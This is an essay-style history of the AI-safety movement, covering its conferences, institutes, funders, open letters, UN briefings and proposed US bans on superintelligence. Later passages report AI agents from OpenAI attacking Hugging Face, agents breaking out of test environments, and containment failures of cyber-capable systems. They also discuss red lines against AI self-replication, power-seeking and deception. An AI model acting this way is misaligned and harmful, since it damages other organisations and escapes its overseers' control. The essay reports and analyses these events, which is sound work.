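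The Summits regularly drew more than 800 people, and the organisers invited doubters, including the environmentalist Bill McKibben in 2006, Brooks in 2007, and Mitchell and Pinker in 2012. They were slower to invite anyone who favoured government regulation. Three days before the first Summit, the computer scientist Hibbard (2006), in *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, complained that no speaker would argue for regulation and suggested the sociologist James Hughes, who spoke the following year.

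The 2010 Summit had the largest consequences. Hassabis and his colleague Shane Legg gave talks there, and that year they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman. Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel, who became the company's first major investor, with £1.4 million. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

At the end of 2012 the institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, a training company that Kurzweil had co-founded. The institute renamed itself MIRI and concentrated on the mathematics of alignment, but in recent years it has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence. Thiel moved in the opposite direction, and in private lectures in 2025, according to the *Washington Post*, he described the Antichrist of this century as someone who wants to stop science and gave Yudkowsky as an example.

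### Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005 with money from James Martin, a computing entrepreneur who was giving Oxford more than £70 million. According to institute lore, as told by Ough, the university seated the two men together at a dinner for donors. FHI began with three researchers, who worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement.

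The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) gave people from outside universities a place to argue with academics. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that FHI started the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2006, and that the forum LessWrong grew out of it. Hanson and Yudkowsky later debated AI takeoff on the blog. Yudkowsky also spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. At FHI's first conference on AI, in January 2011, Hassabis presented his work and the guests received an early manuscript of *Superintelligence*, which had begun as one chapter of a study of existential risks and grown into a separate book.

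The Martin School, which Martin funded at Oxford, gave FHI about £2.5 million between 2006 and 2014. Open Philanthropy, which mostly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, then promised grants of £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. FHI grew to around 40 staff, but much of the second grant went unspent because in 2020 Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped FHI from hiring or raising money. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

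Sandberg blames the faculty's bureaucracy, and says it took 308 emails to get one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. Ough found fault on both sides. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who used to help run FHI, wrote that the institute constantly suffered for being uncooperative. A senior colleague resigned in 2021 with a letter criticising Bostrom's management. By then much of FHI's work had moved elsewhere. Its governance team had become an independent centre, and Leike, who had worked there on alignment, had gone on to lead alignment research at OpenAI.

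### The sceptics at Asilomar, 2009

Academic AI researchers mostly stayed away from the early Summits. In 2008 Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, asked a panel to consider AI's long-term effects. He did so partly because the public was becoming interested in radical predictions. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell. Only one of them, the roboticist Sebastian Thrun, had spoken at a Summit. Bostrom, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky were not on the panel.

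After months of email and telephone discussion, they met in February 2009 at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where molecular biologists had discussed the dangers of recombinant DNA in 1975. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, welcomed the symbolism but stressed that the biologists had recently suspended some of their experiments because progress was so fast, while AI researchers were openly a little disappointed with their own progress.

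One group considered the pace of AI and the loss of control, another nearer-term problems, and a third law and ethics. The panel as a whole was sceptical of an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and large-scale loss of control. Some members wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better, and the panel generally supported work on verifying how complex systems behave. But the first group also proposed telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were. The chairs' report mentions a "rationale" for the scientists' comfort without saying what it was, so readers had little reason to share that comfort except the panel's standing.

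The group on nearer problems did better. It warned that future malware might learn and reason about its targets, and urged research on defences before anyone had seen such an attack. But it was thinking of criminals and hostile governments, not AI agents that break into other companies' systems during a test.

Horvitz's views have since changed considerably. In September 2026, he and 21 co-authors warned in a paper that automated AI research could set off an intelligence explosion.

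### Puerto Rico, 2015

The two groups met in January 2015 at a conference in San Juan held by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that the physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others had started the year before. Horvitz, Selman, Russell and all three founders of DeepMind helped to organise it. FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) gives the programme, which covered the economy, the route to human-level AI, the law, and a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" That session was about what an explosion would probably lead to, whether people could contain a superintelligence, and whether a friendly one was possible. Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk gave the talks, and Vinge, Yudkowsky and Legg joined the panel. No journalists attended, and nobody could publish a speaker's remarks without permission.

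Selman said in *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for his talk, that "a good fraction" of AI researchers had changed their minds since 2009, mainly because machines had begun to see and hear. For fifty years researchers had built planning and reasoning programs on the assumption that something else would supply the perception, and neural networks now did. He admitted that researchers had not predicted this and that many had abandoned neural networks. His admission also weakens the 2009 verdict, because researchers who missed the most important advance of the next five years were not well placed to rule out surprises over the next fifty.

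Selman saw no agreement about what to do. The experiments in 1975 had endangered the laboratories' own staff, and physical containment helped. AI was harder to contain, and banning a harmful use would leave the underlying methods available. He preferred to build safeguards into the systems, such as provable limits on their behaviour or a second program to monitor the first.

The meeting led to an open letter on research priorities, and within two weeks Musk had pledged $10 million to FLI. FLI chose 37 projects from about 300 applications for a first round of grants worth roughly $7 million. Researchers at FHI received $1.8 million of it, according to Sandberg. Selman and two other members of the 2009 panel, Thomas Dietterich and Manuela Veloso, also won grants. Established computer scientists could now get funding for safety research, which probably did as much as any argument to bring them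 into the field.

### Asilomar, 2017

FLI held its next conference at Asilomar, after a workshop where the grant winners presented their results. Conn (2017), in *Beneficial AI 2017*, lists several groups of speakers that would be hard to bring together today. Amodei, then at OpenAI, and Yudkowsky sat on a panel about what could go wrong with AGI. LeCun, Bengio, Hassabis and Schmidhuber discussed how to build human-level AI, and Altman discussed law. At least eight of the 25 members of the 2009 panel attended the conference.

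The session on superintelligence had a panel of Musk, Kurzweil, Bostrom, Hassabis, Russell, Chalmers, Selman, Tallinn and the writer Sam Harris. According to the programme, they were to discuss what would probably happen if people built human-level AGI, and what they would like to happen. The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018) covers the event. When the moderator asked each of them whether superintelligence was possible, only Musk said no, and the audience laughed because they knew how much it worried him. He later said that humanity was heading for either superintelligence or the end of civilisation. The speakers could now joke about a possibility that a panel had wanted to reassure the public about eight years earlier.

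The conference's main product was the 23 Asilomar principles. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) explains how FLI drew up a list from published reports, revised it after surveying the guests, had small groups rewrite it at the conference, and then polled everyone on each version. FLI kept only the principles that at least 90% supported. Under one principle, systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could lead to rapid growth "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". Under another, people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity, and not for one state or organisation.

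A 90% threshold favours wording that people can accept for different reasons. One principle advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Yampolskiy supported it because he thinks people should prepare for the most capable AI possible. The computer scientist Dan Weld agreed with it because, as a scientist, he dislikes unjustified assumptions, but it bothered him because he thought it suggested that superhuman AI was close. He was much more worried about lost jobs and terrorists. Their signatures are therefore weak evidence of how likely either man thought the danger was.

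The principles also had no means of enforcement. By 2023, 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 other people had signed them, according to the California Legislature's resolution of support, *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023). Signing did not oblige a company to say what its "strict" measures were or to let an outsider check them. Amodei's 2026 proposals for a waiting period and outside evaluators are an attempt to supply what that principle left out.

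### Chinese and Western scientists

Bengio, Russell and two Chinese computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, started the International Dialogues on AI Safety in October 2023 to try to bridge a political divide. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists five meetings so far: Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, Shanghai in 2025 and London in 2026.

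The statements have become more specific. The first called for global action in general terms. In Beijing the scientists proposed "red lines" that AI should not cross, including copying or improving itself, seeking power and deceiving its makers. In Venice they considered how to enforce these limits. Developers would have to show their own country's authorities that a system would not cross the lines, and Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* sets out how states could make access to their markets depend on meeting common standards. The scientists also wanted research on ways to verify safety claims independently, which any treaty between rivals would need. Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC in* reports that Hinton joined more than 20 experts in signing the Shanghai statement. The London declaration dealt with losing control of increasingly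 autonomous systems.

The Beijing statement's red line on self-improvement is looser than it sounds. It rules out AI that improves itself without explicit human approval and assistance, so a company whose models do most of its research could argue that it complies as long as people sign off on the work. Although the Dialogues bring together Chinese and American scientists, their best-known signatories already agreed about the danger. The meetings are good evidence that scientists from the two countries can share a view of the risk, but much weaker evidence that either government will act on it or that someone like LeCun would be persuaded.

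### The Curve and the Hinton Lectures

The Curve, a conference that began in Berkeley in November 2024, invites people who disagree about how fast AI will advance and what to do about it. It meets at Lighthaven, a venue run by the organisation that maintains LessWrong, which grew out of FHI's blog. At the second meeting, in October 2025, Clark said he was both optimistic about the technology and deeply afraid of it. After he published the speech, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to shape regulation in its favour.

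The Hinton Lectures in Toronto have the narrower purpose of explaining AI risk to the public. Hinton and the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian body, founded them in 2024. The AI Safety Foundation organises them, and BetaKit's *The Hinton Lectures return as AI’s safety cracks widen*, an article the foundation paid for, also names the insurer Manulife as a sponsor. Steinhardt gave the first series, the alignment researcher Owain Evans the second, and Christiano the third, in November 2026.

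All three lecturers appear in the group photograph from Puerto Rico. Many of the speakers have come from the same small circle for more than a decade, which helps to explain why the same arguments recur and why one member's warning easily looks like independent support for another's. Some newer meetings involve a wider group. In September 2026, about 300 ministers, diplomats, executives and researchers were invited to a United Nations meeting where Bengio spoke. *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026) reports his view that serious danger requires an AI with a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that lets it act.

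### Who paid, and for what

Four funders paid for much of this activity and also put money into the companies. The amounts in the table come from the institutes' accounts, the companies' statements and press reports.

| Funder | Institutes and meetings | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Thiel | About $1.6 million to MIRI | £1.4 million in DeepMind |
| Musk | $10 million to FLI; a sponsor of Asilomar in 2017 | Early investor in DeepMind; less than $45 million to OpenAI as a nonprofit |
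| Tallinn | Puerto Rico and Asilomar; co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | Early investor in DeepMind; led Anthropic's $124 million round in 2021 |
| Open Philanthropy | £14.9 million to FHI; over $14 million to MIRI; a sponsor of Asilomar in 2017 | $30 million to OpenAI as a nonprofit |

(The largest single gift came later. Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who had been at Asilomar in 2017, gave FLI digital coins worth about $665 million in 2021.)

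Funders and researchers were also close. When Open Philanthropy announced its grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, were advising Open Philanthropy and shared a house with its director, Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. By 2021, Amodei and several colleagues had left OpenAI to found Anthropic.

The donors backed both sides because, if someone was going to build superintelligence anyway, they wanted it to be someone who took the danger seriously. Tallinn has said that he invests partly to displace money from investors who don't care about the danger. Musk helped to start OpenAI in 2015 because he distrusted Google's control of DeepMind, which he had invested in. But each new laboratory gave the others a competitor, and competition is now one of the main reasons their leaders give for not slowing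 down.

In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had perhaps done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, by interesting people in it, helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing an opponent, and Hassabis and Legg had planned to build AGI before they met Thiel. Google and others were also hiring neural-network researchers by 2013 for ordinary commercial reasons, so the technology would probably have arrived without the Summits. The meetings had more influence on who ran the leading companies and how many of those people had heard the argument that AI could cause human extinction before they began.

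## Open letters and joint statements

Since 2015, many of the thinkers who met in Puerto Rico and at Asilomar have also signed public letters about AI, often alongside people they disagree with. A letter can gather thousands of names within weeks, far more than the few hundred people a conference can hold at most. Six of these texts attracted wide attention.

| Date | Text and organiser | Request | Signatures | Notable signatories | Notable absentees |
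|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*; Future of Life Institute (FLI) | More research on making AI reliable and beneficial | Over 70 on 11 January 2015; later 11,251 | Hassabis, Hinton, Bengio, LeCun, Musk, Bostrom, Yudkowsky | Kurzweil is not among the prominent names |
| March 2023 | *Pause Giant AI Experiments*; FLI | A halt of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Over 1,100 on 29 March 2023; over 30,000 by that September | Bengio, Russell, Musk, Marcus, Tallinn | Altman, Hinton, LeCun, Kurzweil, Yudkowsky |
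| May 2023 | Statement on extinction risk; Center for AI Safety | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Over 350 on 30 May 2023 | Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Hinton, Bengio, Kurzweil | LeCun, Musk |
| October 2025 | *Statement on Superintelligence*; FLI | Prohibit superintelligence until two conditions are met | Over 1,500 at launch; 134,015 in 2026 | Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Prince Harry, Steve Bannon | Almost certainly Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and LeCun |
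| July 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier*; employees of AI companies | US support for an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research | 1,134 on 28 July 2026 | Amodei, Clark, Pachocki | Altman and Hassabis are not among the leading names |
| October 2026 | Letter on containing AI; announced by Bengio | Isolate AI that can carry out cyberattacks; create an international body to set standards and record incidents | About 400 on 13 October 2026 | Hinton, Bengio | LeCun |

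The totals are not comparable, because the organisers recruited and checked signatories differently. Anyone can sign the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) letters online. In March 2023 the pause letter spread on social media before FLI was ready to publish it, and FLI admitted that some people had maliciously added false names. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organisers of that statement confirmed each name by email or personal contact. *Pacing the Frontier* was open only to employees of leading AI companies, and 267 of them signed anonymously on its first day, according to a copy of the public list (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026).

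### How one text can suit opposing views

The 22-word statement of May 2023 declares that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no probability, date or cause and recommends no policy, so someone who puts the risk at 1% can sign it as readily as someone who puts it at 99%. According to Fortune (2023), Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, wanted a short text to protect its core message. The environmentalist McKibben, who had spoken as a doubter at the first Singularity Summit, signed the statement. He told Fortune that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier, and hoped people might address one such problem in time.

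Every extra claim in a statement gives some readers a reason not to sign. If 80% of a group would accept any given claim, and their doubts about different claims are independent, then only about 11% would accept every claim in a text that makes ten.

*Pacing the Frontier* says that society "may need the option to buy time" and asks the US government to help develop the means of slowing AI. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz argues that asking only for the option won over people who would have rejected a pause. He also thinks it helped that the signatories used the word "pacing" and did not spell out how bad the outcome could be.

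OpenAI employees who signed expressed very different views. Leo Gao described a deadly race that people could survive only by coordinating to slow down. A colleague who writes as "viemccoy" did not favour stopping and looked forward to a galaxy shared with many superintelligences. Ball did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one.

Soares, whose long criticism Mowshowitz reproduces, thinks the letter gave up too much for this breadth. He objects to the phrase "emerging risks", which could mean today's agents breaking out of test environments or future machines overrunning the planet. If engineers disagreed as widely about whether a bridge would collapse, he says, the authorities would close it immediately. A joint statement that the bridge "could help create dramatically better commutes" would look absurd. Mowshowitz agrees that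 the wording is ambiguous but thinks the ambiguity was deliberate and right. The signatures are good evidence that many insiders want a way to slow AI development to exist, but much weaker evidence of how many want it used soon.

The number of people who did not sign is also hard to interpret, because they may have disagreed, feared for their careers or never seen the letter. Mowshowitz quotes a count, based on LinkedIn headcounts, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's signed. Senior researchers were much more likely to sign than these averages suggest.

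### The texts of May 2023 and October 2025

The extinction statement named a danger but proposed no remedy. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The call itself names no danger, but a separate introduction lists several, including economic obsolescence, lost civil liberties, threats to national security and human extinction.

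People could therefore support the prohibition for very different reasons. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* names the right-wing commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck among the signatories, along with Prince Harry, the actor Stephen Fry and the musician Grimes. The two conditions also allow disagreement about how long the ban should last. Someone who thinks no superintelligence can be safe can expect it to be permanent, but Russell called it a "proposal to require adequate safety measures" rather than a ban in the usual sense, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*.

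The difference matters most to the heads of AI companies. Altman could sign the May 2023 statement and keep building more powerful systems, as long as he believed OpenAI was reducing the risk. Signing the October 2025 statement would be inconsistent with continuing to try to build superintelligence before the conditions were met.

The next table compares nine thinkers across the four texts from 2015 to 2025. "Not named" means neither the organisers nor the press listed the person among the prominent signatories, which is weaker evidence than a refusal to sign.

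| Person | January 2015 | March 2023 | May 2023 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Not named | Declined | Signed | Not named |
| Amodei | Not named | Not named | Signed | Not named |
| Hassabis | Signed | Not named | Signed | Not named |
| Hinton | Signed | Declined | Signed | Signed |
| Bengio | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| LeCun | Signed | Declined | Did not sign | Not named |
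| Kurzweil | Not named | Declined | Signed | Not named |
| Bostrom | Signed | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Yudkowsky | Signed | Declined | Not named | Not named |

Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and LeCun almost certainly did not sign the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, because a signature from any of them would have made headlines. This inference is less certain for Kurzweil, Bostrom and Yudkowsky, because a prince also signed and reporters might have overlooked their names.

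Of the nine, only Hinton and Bengio clearly signed both the May 2023 and October 2025 statements. Hinton had refused to sign the March 2023 pause letter. He told the *New York Times* that he did not want to criticise Google or other companies publicly before he resigned, and he later said that a halt in America would not stop China.

The others who rejected the pause letter had conflicting objections. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that it understated the danger and asked for too little. LeCun said he disagreed with its premise. Altman told an audience at MIT that it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Kurzweil thought that "more powerful than GPT-4" was too vague a test, and that anyone who paused would fall behind those who did not. Amodei later said that the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them during a pause.

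Kurzweil objected to the pause letter but signed the extinction statement two months after it, so he took the risk seriously but disagreed with the proposed remedy. LeCun's objection was more fundamental, since he already thought it premature to discuss the safety of machines that nobody knew how to build. Of the six, he is known to have signed only the 2015 letter, which called for research and did not mention extinction or superintelligence.

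The word "prohibition" was not the only reason the company heads did not sign the October 2025 statement. A month earlier, over 200 people had called for governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* points out that the text did not specify the lines. Senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, but their chief executives did not. Amodei did sign *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, which asked for preparation and set no deadline. OpenAI endorsed that letter as a company, although Altman was not among its leading signatories.

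None of Meta's leaders signed the extinction statement, but 62 Meta employees, including the chief scientist of its AI division, had signed *Pacing the Frontier* by the end of the first day, according to akrolsmir's copy. LeCun had left the company by then. Mowshowitz noticed that Musk's company was the only leading developer conspicuously absent.

### Why experts signed the pause letter

Two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), tried to find out why early signatories of the pause letter had signed it. For *Why They're Worried*, they emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public, along with nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Signatories without time for an interview could fill in a form with questions such as whether a moratorium was necessary and whether it would happen. The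 interviewees worked on five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and company heads.

Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter described. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, said he "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

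They signed anyway because they all thought companies were developing AI too fast and wanted to say so in public. Some wanted to help the developers. The neuroethicist Peter Reiner thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious, since a company that slows down alone may lose to its rivals. Others hoped to reach governments. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would. Many simply wanted the public to pay attention.

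The signatories worried mostly about near-term problems such as false information, convincing fraud by email and cloned voices, people's attachment to chatbots, lost jobs and military use. Struckman and Kupiec traced most of these worries to developers releasing systems whose behaviour they could not explain. The signatories disagreed about solutions. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, wanted outsiders to be able to examine OpenAI's data and training methods, but did not want the company to stop its work. The software researcher James Koppel thought nobody should build anything more powerful than GPT-4 if it had even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity.

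The study has limits. About three-quarters of the people contacted did not contribute, MIT was overrepresented in the sample, and the paper, which the students wrote for a course, had not been peer-reviewed. The interviews took place in April and May 2023, by which time the leading companies had shown no sign of pausing, so some signatories may have forgotten that they once had higher hopes. But hindsight does not explain Vardi's disagreement with the text, and the Future of Life Institute itself said that not all signatories fully agreed with it.

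These answers show that people can sign a letter without accepting every line, so the earlier arithmetic about ten claims is too pessimistic. The roboticist Benjamin Rosman said he weighed up the pause letter and found that "on average the sentiment is aligned" with his own beliefs. Signing it therefore doesn't establish that someone thinks AI threatens human survival.

### What the letters achieved

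A letter can appear influential because events turn out as its signatories wanted for other reasons. The best evidence that it had an effect is that someone who acted cited it, or took the specific step requested in it with no other obvious cause.

The 2015 letter has the clearest result. Four days after its release, Musk announced his $10 million donation. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, described the donation as money for grants to carry out the letter's request. The letter may not have been the only cause, because Musk had attended the Puerto Rico conference earlier that month. The request was also unusually easy to satisfy, since one rich donor could pay for research without asking any company to give up anything.

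No leading company paused in response to the March 2023 letter. In April, Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, but he did not attribute this to the letter, which he criticised on the same occasion. Musk, who had signed the letter, announced an AI company, xAI, in July. Reiner thought companies might have slowed down a little, but said it was impossible to know how fast they would have gone without the letter.

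The pause letter had more effect on politicians. In April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI law cited it when they called for a world summit on AI. They found some of its statements alarmist but accepted its central message. In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, also pointed to a stronger draft of the EU law, hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. Those are harder to attribute to the letter, because the European Commission had proposed the law in 2021 and the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave politicians other reasons to act. But Marcus, another signatory, complained in the same article that no new laws had passed.

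The extinction statement's success is hard to judge because "global priority" is a vague term. The statement did reach politicians. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, shared it and wrote that his government was looking at the matter very carefully. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address to the European Parliament in September 2023. Britain held a summit on AI safety that November, but the statement probably didn't cause it, since Sunak had already discussed the dangers with Altman, Amodei and Hassabis six days before the statement came out. The statement probably did make it easier to talk about extinction in public, which was one of its stated aims.

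No government has adopted the prohibition that FLI's signatories called for in October 2025, and the companies have continued to build more capable systems. Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that FLI's own polling found 64% support for the proposal and 5% for leaving things as they were. The polling is evidence that many people agreed with the statement, but not that it changed their minds. OpenAI came closer to the signatories' position in November 2026, when it wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, but the attack on Hugging Face is a more likely reason for this than a statement from a year earlier.

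The same attack makes it hard to measure the influence of *Pacing the Frontier*. On 21 July 2026, a week before the letter appeared, OpenAI revealed that its agents had carried out the attack. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the incident led OpenAI to pause training, and that Altman later said the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt. He could have reached that view without the letter. The letter's direct effects were smaller but easier to identify. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it almost immediately, and Kokotajlo raised the odds of a careful approach in his forecasts, largely in response to it. Amodei, who had signed the letter, gave his September essay almost the same title.

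The US government could already slow the release of AI models. Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks that summer to comply with export controls, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 (Fortune, 2026). But officials had few clear rules to follow, and the employees wanted an international system that could deliberately slow research. The voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September did not create one.

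The roughly 400 scientists who signed the October 2026 letter argued that voluntary promises were not enough. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekânın Öncülerinden Uyarı* (2026) lists their three requests. They asked companies to keep AI that can carry out cyberattacks in highly secure isolation, ideally with no internet connection for now. They asked governments to create an international body to set standards for operating connected models safely. They also asked companies to report containment failures to that body and eventually to the public.

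This letter was closer to LeCun's view than the earlier warnings were. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* reports that the signatories called some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices" and thought better isolation could have prevented them. LeCun also blames poor engineering, but he did not sign. He has long opposed regulating research, so he may have objected more to the proposed international body than to the letter's explanation of the incidents.

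News reports about the letter also mentioned two government decisions that came before it. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, the EU's technology chief had said four days before it that the bloc's existing law was sufficient to deal with rogue AI. Two days before the letter, the Trump administration had lifted its block on American companies giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models. The behaviour of OpenAI and Anthropic supported the scientists' argument. Tamindir cites a Reuters report from the day of the letter that the two companies were trying to limit what outside evaluators could do with the information they gathered, weeks after agreeing to admit them.

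## Advice to governments, public campaigns and their critics

Many of the people who signed these letters have also advised governments in person. In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license the most powerful AI systems. Marcus, who testified beside him, wanted an agency too. In July Amodei, Bengio and Russell warned the same subcommittee about severe risks. LeCun, then at Meta, told another Senate committee in September that companies should remain free to publish their models for anyone to use.

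Altman's advice has since changed twice. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous for American leadership. By September 2026 he was again among the industry leaders asking for more oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

### Summits and a shared report

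Britain held the first summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In Seoul the following May, 16 companies promised to define an intolerable level of risk and not to develop or deploy a model whose risk exceeded it. But each company chose its own level, and nobody could enforce the promise.

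Governments then lost interest in the subject. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the US vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and not its safety, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the final statement. Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity. The Bletchley summit had "safety" in its title, but the Paris meeting was called an "Action Summit" and the one in New Delhi in February 2026 an "Impact Summit".

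The most lasting product of the Bletchley summit is the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. Ninety-six experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025. Thirty countries, the United Nations, the EU and the OECD each nominated someone to an advisory panel, which could comment on drafts, but the writers had the final say. On the UN's climate panel, by contrast, governments approve the summary line by line. The AI report can therefore include findings that a government dislikes, but no government has to accept them.

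The report summarises research and recommends no policies. Where experts disagree, it describes the range of opinion. On loss of control, for example, the first edition said that some experts thought it implausible, some likely, and others fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. The senior advisers included Hinton and Russell, but also Narayanan, who doubts much of what they say. This arrangement offers some protection against bias from the chair, who campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. It also means that the report doesn't tell ministers which experts are right.

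The report describes an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may choose useless or harmful rules, while one that waits for proof may find that the danger has already arrived. More than 100 experts worked on the second edition, published in February 2026. *Time* reported that the United States had backed the first edition but did not back the second.

### Hinton's briefings and the Security Council

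Hinton, a Nobel laureate, prefers to talk to politicians directly. He said in 2024 that he had advised officials in Downing Street to consider a universal basic income, because AI would destroy many jobs. In November 2026 he planned to tell government leaders in Dublin about Christiano's 18-month warning, which is Christiano's subjective judgement.

The UN Security Council first discussed AI in 2023. It heard from two sceptics, LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, at a second meeting in December 2024. On 23 September 2026 it heard from Altman, Amodei, Bengio and Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face. "We could lose control of the future to AI," Altman said, according to Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026).

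Amodei made the most specific requests, asking countries to ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons, adopt common standards for testing models, improve ways of verifying compliance, and report serious incidents to one another, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Bengio criticized the companies, two of whose heads were in the room. He said governments should not accept the companies' claim that they were trapped in a race, because the race was "the product of choices" the companies had made, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*.

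Delangue drew a different lesson from the attack on his company, telling the council that the world needed open-source AI more than ever. Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to defend itself because comparable American ones came with more restrictions. His experience is a real problem for proposals to limit access to powerful models, since limits that stop attackers can also keep victims from using those models to defend themselves.

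The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed a global regulator and wanted international cooperation to focus on sharing good practice. China's ambassador called for stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation. Amodei's most modest request had the best prospects. The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that the United States and China were already discussing a system for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, and the United States announced one two days after the council met.

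### From an argument to a bill

The 2023 pause letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if companies would not stop by themselves. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez quoted that request in March 2026, when they announced a bill for a moratorium on AI data centres. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, also cites Hassabis, who had said he would support a pause if other companies and countries paused too, and Amodei, who had said much the same about slowing down. An American law could satisfy only part of Hassabis's condition and none of Amodei's, because it would not bind China.

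On 3 September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence itself. They referred to the attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Their definition of superintelligence narrowed before the bill appeared. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. That would have banned AGI on most definitions, and arguably some existing models. The press release of 23 September, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covered only systems that outperform people across most domains, which is still a lower bar than Bostrom's definition sets.

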